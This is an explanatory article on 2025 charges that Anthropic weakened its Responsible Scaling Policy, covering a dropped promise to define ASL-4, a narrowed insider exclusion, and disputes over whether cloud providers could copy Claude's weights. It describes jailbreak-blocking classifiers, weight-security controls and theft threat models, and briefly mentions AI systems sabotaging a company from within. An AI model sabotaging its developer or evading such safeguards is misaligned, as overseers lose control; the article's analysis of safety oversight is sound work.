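# Habryka, Lovely, Greenblatt and the 2025 charges that Anthropic backpedalled on its safety commitments

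## Anthropic's policy and its promises, from 2023 to the launch of Claude Opus 4

In 2025 three critics accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, of weakening or breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary public policy on catastrophic risk first issued in September 2023. In May the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in his newsletter, Obsolete. He wrote that the company had dropped a promise to define the next safety level before releasing a model at the current one. That same week Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had narrowed a security standard just before applying it. In November Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company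 was probably falling short of even the narrowed standard. His reason was that the companies whose data centers run Claude could copy the models.

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as a disaster that causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, with an AI model as its direct and necessary cause. The company modeled the policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens. Anthropic lists nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026.

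### How the policy works

An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered tier of safeguards with two parts. The Deployment Standard covers misuse of a model by customers or Anthropic's own staff, and the Security Standard covers theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. A model needs a higher tier when it reaches a Capability Threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability, or when Anthropic can no longer rule out that it has.

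Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, defines a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic measures the help against what the same people could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialized expertise at the start.

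Testing begins with a preliminary check of whether a model is notably more capable than the last one that Anthropic assessed in full. A model qualifies if it represents at least a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in method, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. It then undergoes a comprehensive assessment. Staff map how an attacker might use the model to build a weapon, test whether it has the skills required, and try to draw out its full ability. They must test versions without safety training, because a thief or a persistent user might get past the model's refusals. They also forecast how far the results might improve before the next round.

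To avoid applying the stronger safeguards, Anthropic must argue in a Capability Report that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then decide whether the case holds. If it does not, the company must treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, even without finding that it is dangerous. For CBRN-3, that means meeting both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard, and running further tests to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. The next threshold, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to the weapons program of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet published.

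If the ASL-3 safeguards are not ready, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain responses or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If they cannot do so, Anthropic must replace the model with a less capable one or, if the gap is in security, delete the weights. It must also pause training of any equally or more capable model until it meets the ASL-3 Security Standard. A gap in the Deployment Standard alone does not trigger the pause. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher steps.

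Anthropic makes all of these judgments itself. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board, receive the decision and the reports behind it before a release, but the policy gives outsiders no power to block the release. Anthropic did promise to commission a third-party review about once a year, which would check whether it had followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right.

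### The promises of 2023

Version 1.0 had the same logic but more fixed numbers and dates. It sorted both models and safeguards into levels, and Anthropic classed Claude 2, its best model at the time, as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

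Anthropic left ASL-4 and all higher levels undefined, on the ground that definitions written so early would not last. Instead it made what it called iterative commitments, promising to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" and to do likewise for each later level. Elsewhere in the same document, it made a stricter promise to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". This wording set an earlier deadline, the start of training at the new level, and required warning sign evaluations as well as a description of the danger. These evaluations are tests meant to show that a model is approaching a dangerous level before it gets there.

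Anthropic's best-known promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. It added that it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, likewise describes the old policy as a commitment to halt development and deployment if the required safeguards were not ready in time.

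To make the pause workable, Anthropic built in a margin. It would test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which it expected the danger to begin. A model that just missed triggering one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still have only about two thirds of that amount.

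The 2023 policy tied Anthropic's promise to define the next level to its promise to pause. If a model came close to the next level's risks, Anthropic could not resume training until it had defined that level, updated the policy and put the security measures in place. A missing definition of ASL-4 could therefore hold up a training run.

### What version 2.0 changed

Anthropic replaced this text on October 15, 2024. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the new version as more flexible but still bound by the core commitment not to train or deploy models without safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic also published a review of the policy's first year, which found a few cases where the company had not followed the letter of its rules. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had swapped some test tasks without updating the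 policy. Some tests had lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and those in one domain had not been designed around the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk, which seems fair on the facts it gave. In two of the four cases, though, it responded by relaxing the rule. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well, and it dropped the sixfold margin because the science of evaluation could not support a precise one. Still, the new text gave readers fewer numbers to check the company's conduct against.

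The largest change was to the meaning of the levels. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the term ASL refers only to groups of safeguards and no longer to models. Capability Thresholds describe dangerous abilities instead, so one ability can require stronger security without also requiring stronger deployment measures. A footnote in version 1.0 had already described safeguards as the primary meaning of the term and "ASL-3 model" as a convenient shorthand, so the break was smaller than it may appear. But it did make the old promise harder to apply, because the deadline "by the time we reach ASL-3" is less clear if ASL-3 is a set of protections that a company may adopt early rather than a kind of model.

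Anthropic also changed the thresholds. The ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggered ASL-3 safeguards and became a checkpoint for further testing, because the company had concluded that the level of ability it first had in mind did not warrant them. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

Anthropic kept a weaker version of its promise to define the next level. It promised to add the thresholds that would require ASL-4, and to test any model that crossed the ASL-3 thresholds against these "forthcoming" ones before deploying it. The deadline had thus moved from before training to before release. Anthropic no longer promised to have specific warning sign evaluations ready in advance, and it warned that its update might not cover every risk.

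Anthropic did not mention this narrowing in the changelog, the list of amendments at the end of the policy. It did say there that it had stopped relying on prespecified tests in general, arguing that they go out of date quickly and may miss new risks. A careful reader might have inferred the narrowing from that. Anthropic did not record its decision to drop the original commitment until March 2025, when it added this to the changelog with version 2.1.

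### How Anthropic may change the policy

None of these revisions broke the published rules for making revisions. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text before it takes effect and record any differences from the previous version in the changelog. The October 2024 changelog only partly met this last requirement.

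The amendment procedure governs who makes a change and how the public learns of it, but does not limit what the change may be. It requires no notice period, so a new version can take effect as soon as it is public. The Trust must be consulted but has no stated veto, although it has some indirect influence through the directors it elects. The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes amendments, approves releases, and receives staff reports of noncompliance. He or the CEO also decides what ambiguous passages mean. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024.

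Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards in response to what others did. In 2023 it said it could imagine loosening them substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Version 2.0 introduced a broader exception, which version 2.2 kept. If another frontier developer passed or was about to pass a Capability Threshold without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate.

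The argument for the exception is that if a competitor's unprotected model already helps amateurs to build weapons, Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small. Anthropic had given the argument against it in version 1.0, where it declined to count other companies' models when measuring the risk from its own, for fear of a "race to the bottom". The later policy kept a version of that principle in its thresholds, which compare a model with the resources of 2023, but allowed competitors' conduct to affect the safeguards. Anthropic did not invoke the exception for either of its 2025 amendments and gave other reasons for both.

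### The launch of Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some of the outside experts who probed the model also reported that its behavior was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, but because of these results it could no longer rule that out. After the Sonnet 3.7 launch, it had already decided to apply the ASL-3 safeguards to its next most advanced model before they became mandatory, to gain practice. It concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further testing allowed.

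The main addition to the deployment safeguards was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor what users type and what Claude writes and block a narrow range of harmful material. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable requests. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were aimed mainly at universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's protections across many questions. Anthropic worried much less about a user extracting a single fact, because building a weapon takes long, repeated assistance. It supplemented the classifiers with slower monitoring of past conversations, payments to researchers who report jailbreaks, and a process for retraining the classifiers within days or weeks of a new attack. Vetted customers with legitimate scientific needs could obtain exemptions.

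Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. To access model weights, an employee now needed a physical security key, a justification and a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Company devices would run only approved software. Another control limited the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Model weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would slow a theft and give staff time to notice it. Anthropic called this control preliminary and expected it to provide that much protection only over time. The company also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just within the 5 to 10% it had expected the standard to require.

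Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic must be highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights, including those by criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. An amendment that took effect eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4 also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. For models running in other companies' data centers, Anthropic required its partners to apply equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval of access to deployed models.

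## May 2025: the complaints by Garrison Lovely and Ryan Greenblatt

Lovely published his article on May 22, 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by this point, but Lovely could find no public definition in the policy. He also complained that the company had dropped the promise without drawing attention to the change.

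A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed the meaning of the levels. The spokesperson explained why the old promise no longer applied, but did not dispute that Anthropic had made it and then given it up. The spokesperson rejected the claim that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time", citing the rule that the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

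Lovely replied that the Trust seemed to be behind schedule. TIME had reported in May 2024, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the Trust would appoint three of five directors by that November. Six months after the deadline, Anthropic's website listed only four directors, and the company had not answered his question about this when he published. At least one seat was therefore empty, although four names alone do not show how many directors the Trust had chosen. The delay mattered to his argument because the Trust influences changes to the policy largely through the directors it elects.

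After publication, Anthropic told Lovely that the current policy did define the Capability Thresholds for ASL-4. He added this to the article but objected that the original promise had also covered warning sign evaluations. He also clarified that the dropped promise was discussed in a redline, a marked-up comparison of two versions, linked from Anthropic's website.

### What Anthropic had defined

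Mikhail Samin repeated Lovely's charge on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He went further than Lovely, concluding that nobody could trust Anthropic's commitments when they conflicted with its commercial interests, and that people should not work there on making models more capable. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and comments in a personal capacity, replied, "This is false." He wrote that the policy clearly specified two ASL-4 thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for both before release and found that it had reached neither.

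Samin apologized and retracted the post. He said he had only glanced at the policy's table of contents and had relied on Lovely's reporting. He remembered the 2023 promise as being about thresholds, not safeguards.

That concession went too far. When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it said that it had not yet written its ASL-4 measures but that "our commitment is to write them before we reach ASL-3". Lovely joined the thread and quoted the stricter sentence from the policy itself, which promised ASL-4 evaluations before Anthropic first trained an ASL-3 model. Hubinger agreed that the terminology was confusing but said that the company had not dropped ASL-4. Lovely replied that he had meant only that the policy had changed since 2023.

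The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) show how much of ASL-4 existed when Opus 4 came out:

| Capability Threshold | What a model could do | Safeguards that Anthropic requires or expects | Had Anthropic specified them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons | ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards | Yes |
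| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons program of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards | No, it promised details in a future update |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security Standard, plus a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks from misaligned models | Yes |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress, to roughly a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, and probably another written case | Only the aim of preventing theft by states |

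Hubinger was right that Anthropic had defined thresholds beyond ASL-3. It had also given a test for CBRN-4, which was whether a model could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. But he was wrong to call AI R&D-4 an ASL-4 threshold, because it requires only the ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic was already applying to Opus 4. Another participant in the thread worried that a model could therefore reach AI R&D-4, and be able to replace junior researchers, without triggering any new protection against misuse. Hubinger's mistake didn't mean a threshold had gone untested, since a model that falls short of AI R&D-4 also falls short of the higher AI R&D-5.

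The rest of Lovely's complaint was right. Anthropic had published nothing on what the ASL-4 Deployment Standard would contain, and had stated only a goal for security. It promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold. The 2023 promise would have required that description one level earlier, giving outsiders time to judge the safeguards before the company had a model that needed them.

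The case is less clear for the evaluations. Anthropic tested Opus 4 against higher thresholds, and Hubinger noted that the details were in the system card, the technical report that accompanied the model. So the company had ASL-4 evaluations of some kind, but it had not committed to particular ones in its policy beforehand, although the 2023 text required it to.

One reader of Obsolete asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its promise, since it had applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and had not determined that Opus 4 needed them. This defense is weak against the stricter 2023 wording, which set the deadline at the point when the ASL-3 tests were triggered, whether or not there was a final finding of danger. A better defense is that the promise was no longer in the policy by May 2025, because Anthropic had withdrawn it shortly before it would have come due. Whether withdrawing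 the promise was much better than breaking it depends partly on how openly the company did so.

### How openly Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic wrote in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on March 31, that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to have the evaluations for each level ready before it built models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. A copy archived on April 2 contains this passage on its last page, so the decision was public seven weeks before the launch, and Anthropic did not add the passage in response to Lovely.

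Anthropic's reason was that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so the old promise would add needless complexity. The table above partly supports this: AI R&D-4 requires stronger security but no stronger deployment safeguards, so there is no single "next level". But this is an objection to the form of the promise, and Anthropic could instead have promised to publish tests and safeguards for the next threshold in each domain. Its commitment to reconsider a list is much weaker than that.

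On its website, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and announced the new commitment to reevaluate its thresholds, but didn't mention the commitment it replaced. The site also has no redline for version 2.1, so the redline Lovely mentioned in his correction was presumably the one for version 2.2, where the March entry would have appeared as part of the existing changelog. A commenter on his article fairly asked him to make clear that Anthropic had recorded the change in its changelog, "albeit not so explicitly on their website".

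"Quietly" is therefore a reasonable description of the website summary and of the October 2024 revision, in which Anthropic narrowed the promise without listing the change, but not of the changelog for version 2.1. Samin read the website summary correctly but exaggerated when he claimed that Anthropic had told basically no one.

Lovely did not think this change was very harmful. On LessWrong, a reader asked whether the 2023 policy was better understood as Anthropic's best plan at the time, which it could reasonably revise. Lovely replied that Anthropic had chosen the word "commit" and could have used another if it was unsure of meeting the standard. He called the change "small potatoes" compared with recent conduct at other leading AI companies, but objected that commitments are not worth much if a company can change them. In the article he had credited Anthropic with following through on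 most of its commitments, and he accepted that it should update details as it learned more. He wanted it to distinguish such updates from going back on a promise, and to clearly flag any change important enough to involve the Trust.

### The insider exclusion of May 14

The day after the launch, Greenblatt (2025) raised a different complaint in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, having first posted it on X. He accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet its own requirements. He meant the May 14 amendment, which narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard eight days before Anthropic first applied it. When a commenter linked to this argument under the Obsolete article on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lovely agreed that the security change was "a more significant walkback" than the one he had reported.

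The amendment changed one footnote. In both versions, Anthropic lists its own employees among the people from whom it must protect model weights, and then uses the footnote to limit that duty:

| | Version 2.1 (March 31, 2025) | Version 2.2 (May 14, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk that Anthropic promises to mitigate | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk", meaning risk from insiders without access to systems that process model weights |
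| Insiders outside the standard | Highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised | Sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state has compromised |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | No definition | Having standing access to systems that process model weights, or being able to request temporary access |

Version 2.1 excluded insiders from the standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and working for a state, while version 2.2 excluded those who were either. The new definition of "sophisticated" also depended on access rather than skill, so an employee who knew nothing about hacking met it if their job involved access to the right systems. As a result, the standard no longer covered the people best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic still launched Opus 4 with controls against them, such as requiring a second person's approval for access to weights, but it no longer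 had to show that these controls were good enough to stop such an insider. Who counts as an insider became a central question in November, when Habryka applied the standard to other companies' data centers.

Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its website. Greenblatt doubted that it was minor. Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" were or how many people could access them. He guessed that the phrase covered anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, a group that might include a high fraction of the technical staff.

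If so, he argued, the exclusion would weaken protection against outsiders too. Organized criminals commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic still promised to be highly protected against such groups, but Greenblatt doubted it could be if an ordinary technical employee could steal the weights. He added that security-conscious staff often judge a company's defenses by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Once the standard excluded them, they would find it harder to tell whether Anthropic was meeting it, and to complain if it was not.

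In its changelog, Anthropic defended the change by discussing the two thresholds that require ASL-3 security. The danger at CBRN-3 is that large numbers of people gain access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. At AI R&D-4, the main danger is that AI systems sabotage the company from within, which generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights.

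Greenblatt replied that thieves might want a model for reasons other than weapons, especially as models became more valuable, and that a stolen model could then spread widely. He added that methods for drawing out its abilities would improve in the meantime. Still, he was somewhat sympathetic to the view that security mattered less at this threshold.

He objected more strongly to the security requirements for models that could do AI research. A model able to replace an entry-level researcher would work quickly and cheaply, and he guessed that it might make AI research about one and a half times as fast. If a hostile or less careful group stole it, the risk could rise considerably. Anthropic required only ASL-3 security for every model between AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, and he estimated that it might not require stronger security until its models had sped up research about fivefold. He proposed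 that AI R&D-4 should trigger ASL-4 security instead, although he did not expect even that to withstand a determined attack by a state.

In its defense, Anthropic mostly gives reasons in the changelog to think that theft matters little at these thresholds, whoever the thief is. If that is right, it is unclear why Anthropic requires the ASL-3 Security Standard at either threshold, since the purpose of that standard is to prevent theft. Only the claim about the small number of employees is specific to insiders, and outsiders could not check it without knowing how many people had access.

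### Whether Anthropic had complied before the change

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been violating the policy before amending it. If Anthropic's protections met only the new standard when it concluded that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 security, and it imposed no temporary restrictions, it would have been out of compliance from then until May 14. He could see no other reason for the company to change the standard when it did.

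Greenblatt listed several ways Anthropic might still have complied. It might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or kept the weights only in secure storage until the amendment took effect, deleting any other copies. An extra security review, not required by the policy, might have found a shortfall late, leading the company to restrict access until it had changed the rule. Or it might have decided only after May 14 that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Greenblatt hoped this last explanation was wrong, because it would mean the decision came no more than eight days before the release. He thought it would be especially bad if the company had delayed its tests until the standard was lower.

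Another possibility is that Anthropic wanted a clearer standard, because "most insider risk" is vague and the company had to document that it met the standard before releasing Opus 4. That would not explain why it set the new standard so low. The timing is suspicious, but it does not establish a violation. Whether there was one depends on when Anthropic reached its conclusion about Opus 4 and what protections it had in place that day, and Greenblatt knew neither. His broader complaint was that the public had to take the company's word for both.

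The charge that Anthropic acted "quietly" is weaker here than in Lovely's case. Anthropic stated the new exclusion on its website, gave its reasons in the changelog and published a redline, and Greenblatt said he appreciated this. The charge that it acted "at the last minute" is harder to dispute. One user on the Effective Altruism Forum partly defended the timing, arguing that a company often understands a risk better as a decision approaches and might honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. The user conceded that outsiders cannot easily tell an honest judgment from a biased one, and thought voluntary policies were useful mainly for showing how a company is thinking.

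Greenblatt answered that a late change denies people time to comment on a policy and press for a better one. He accepted that a reasonable company might make such a change, but he wanted a norm against substantially weakening a policy just as it comes into use, particularly when the company does not explain the timing. The other user then suggested that companies should allow at least a short period for public comment before a change takes effect, which Anthropic's rules did not require.

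Greenblatt did not claim that the weaker standard had made Opus 4 very dangerous. He guessed that current models would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year if they had no safeguards. He did not regard this as an existential risk, and he thought a temporary lapse in Opus 4's security would not matter much. He also considered other companies' safety policies mostly worse. In his view, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have reached the ASL-3 level, and their makers had much weaker protections.

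Greenblatt also doubted the testing of Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day under the older safeguards. Anthropic reported that the model had improved only modestly and had not approached the ASL-3 thresholds. Greenblatt questioned whether anyone could be confident of that when models already outperformed expert virologists on some of the best available tests. He wanted outside audits and public risk assessments, at a minimum, before anyone relied on companies' safety policies, and he predicted that Anthropic's leaders would edit their own rather than openly break it.

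## November 2025: Habryka's charge that the security standard was not being met

In May, Greenblatt had asked how many of Anthropic's own staff the new insider exclusion covered. On November 18, 2025, Habryka asked about the staff of other companies in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Claude runs in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build their own AI models, and the machines there hold copies of Claude's weights. Habryka argued that Anthropic had promised to protect the weights even from these companies and probably could not.

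Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, had made the same point in a LessWrong comment more than two months before Habryka. In an October thread in *davekasten's shortform*, Dave Kasten, an AI policy advocate, objected that Stein-Perlman had asserted the point without arguing for it. Kasten said that Anthropic routinely discussed the danger of insiders at a compute provider, so it had hardly overlooked the problem. Stein-Perlman doubted that Anthropic's staff would claim to have solved it, and expected them to answer with something like "out of scope for ASL-3 or oops".

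Habryka sided with Stein-Perlman and offered several guesses about what had happened. Some people at Anthropic might have known that the policy promised more than the company could deliver, but gone ahead under competitive pressure and hoped to catch up. The security team might have lost touch with the people writing the policy. He also acknowledged that Anthropic might have built a new kind of protection at its providers, in which case he would be wrong.

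He sent Anthropic a version of the argument privately, a month or two before he published it. On November 18 Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia that would bring Claude to Microsoft's data centers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, expressed concern about Microsoft's security, which prompted Habryka to tidy up his message and post it the same day.

### The argument

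Habryka began with the text of version 2.2 of the policy, which lists "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers Anthropic must keep out and makes no explicit exception for teams at the companies that host its models.

Habryka considered whether Amazon, Google and Microsoft might fall under a different exclusion, which covers about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can devise new attacks using unknown software flaws. The people he consulted thought this unlikely because no state would be behind the theft, the thieves would not need a new kind of attack, and a list that included Amazon and Google would be hard to limit to about ten. The second reason is weak, because Anthropic excluded these groups for what they can do, regardless of what they do in a particular case, but the third is better. Neither of the Anthropic employees who answered Habryka in public relied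 on this exclusion.

His next premise was that the weights sit in ordinary data centers. He inferred this from the many regions in which Amazon and Google offer Claude, and saw no sign that Anthropic used only the high-security facilities that providers run for governments. He also thought it unlikely that Anthropic could reliably check for itself who physically accessed the machines.

He then argued that a provider could steal the weights if it wanted to. If a senior executive approved the theft, the provider's own specialists would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent team would succeed without much difficulty. He cited an Anthropic white paper on what data centers would need to keep a model secret even from the hardware's owner. Most of these measures were not standard practice, and Habryka took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's providers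 did not yet have them all.

This step is the least certain because it is an inference from what data centers usually do to what Anthropic's providers do. Kasten had already objected to it in October. He argued that a company without perfect technical isolation can compensate with other controls, for example by satisfying itself that Amazon's procedures keep Amazon's own insiders out. He added that the providers also run classified systems for the US government and presumably know how to guard against insiders. Habryka replied that those systems were in separate facilities, and that ordinary facilities did not meet the same standard.

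Under the November post, another commenter defended the ordinary facilities too. Amazon's Nitro System, which isolates customers' work on its servers, is designed so that no Amazon employee can reach customer data. The security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The commenter thought Habryka had confused physical access to a server with access to the data on it. Habryka replied that hardware security has a long history of failing against people with unrestricted physical access.

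The Nitro evidence is more specific than anything Habryka offered about Amazon. But it mainly concerns employees working against their company's controls, and is less reassuring if the company itself decides to defeat those controls. Neither side cited information about any special terms Anthropic might have negotiated with its providers. So "probably" was about as strong a claim as Habryka's evidence could support.

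In a postscript, Habryka added that he understood Microsoft's data centers to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guessed that many outside groups without a state's resources could now obtain Anthropic's model weights. If so, Anthropic would be violating its security standard however it defined an insider. But his only evidence was Microsoft's reputation, and he said he was "really not confident" of the claim.

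### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied first. He wrote that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named, and agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

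This did not fully answer the charge. Anthropic could apply the ASL-3 Security Standard everywhere and still be exposed to a provider's executives if the standard did not cover them. Habryka therefore asked Clinton whether he was confident that no provider could extract the weights, even with high-level backing. Habryka said a yes would mean Anthropic was in compliance on everything outside the postscript, although he would remain skeptical with only Clinton's word for it. According to Habryka, Clinton replied by email that the May amendment addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders, and added some comments off the record.

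Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the policy, gave the same answer in public. He wrote that the threat Habryka described was "out of scope for our RSP", as the amendment made clear. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable.

Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors. He argued that a wider meaning led to absurd results. If the executives of any company that received the weights counted as insiders, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the heads of rival companies with a request not to use them, and still comply with its policy.

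Karnofsky then searched for the term "insider risk" and found a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that seemed to support his reading. He saw people with authorized access as a natural category, whoever employed them, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and a company already has selfish reasons to vet them and limit their number. A commenter in the thread checked how the research organization RAND used "insider" in a report on securing model weights, which Anthropic lists in the policy as guidance. One passage gave company employees as an example of insiders, which implied that there were others, but nearly every other passage mentioned only employees.

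### What the wording supports

The wording of the policy mostly favors Habryka. Anthropic attached its footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers. In the changelog, it justified the exclusion by citing the small number of "employees" who might be able to steal a model. In its May report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also classed attacks on cloud providers as supply chain attacks, along with tampering with software libraries, which suggests it thought of providers as outside suppliers.

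The same report contains some evidence for Karnofsky. Anthropic required its partners to have "insider threat protections", among other controls, so it did sometimes use "insider" for other companies' staff. But in that passage it was asking partners to guard against these people, not exempting them from the standard.

Karnofsky said that his view of the danger had influenced his reading. At the current level of AI ability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and thought it was enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. He may well have been right about the risk, and Habryka called the position reasonable. But Anthropic uses nearly the same words to describe its weaker ASL-2 Security Standard, under which a system "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". For ASL-3, it had promised to be highly protected against most attackers, including corporate espionage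 teams. Karnofsky had given a reason to adopt a lower standard, but had not shown that Anthropic met the existing one.

The two also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the readers he had consulted had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, and that there were probably fewer insiders at partner companies than at Anthropic.

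Habryka pointed out that this was not what the policy said. Anthropic had defined a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", and many people can access a machine without permission to see what is on it. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves. He did not know, "even after asking around", why the policy was worded that way.

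This left three possible meanings, with different consequences for the charge:

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | How many people the standard leaves out | What the charge then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to the systems | 50 to 100, as Habryka and his readers had expected | Whether a provider's team could take the weights |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to the systems | 2,000 to 3,000, by Habryka's guess | Very little, because the exclusion covers most of the people he was worried about |
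| Anyone, at any company, with authorized access to the weights | Far fewer at the providers, according to Karnofsky | Whether other people at a provider could take the weights |

If access to the systems is enough to put someone outside the standard, Anthropic has a nearly complete answer to Habryka, but its promise is much weaker than readers had supposed. This answer also makes Greenblatt's objection from May more serious, because criminals could take over the account of each additional person outside the standard.

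If only authorized access counts, the charge still holds. Karnofsky accepted this in his last substantial reply, saying that the standard did cover attacks by provider staff who could reach the machines but had no authorized access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but added that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought Karnofsky was probably mistaken, but did not know how to take the question further. They were again disagreeing about whether a theft would succeed, which was the weakest part of the original argument.

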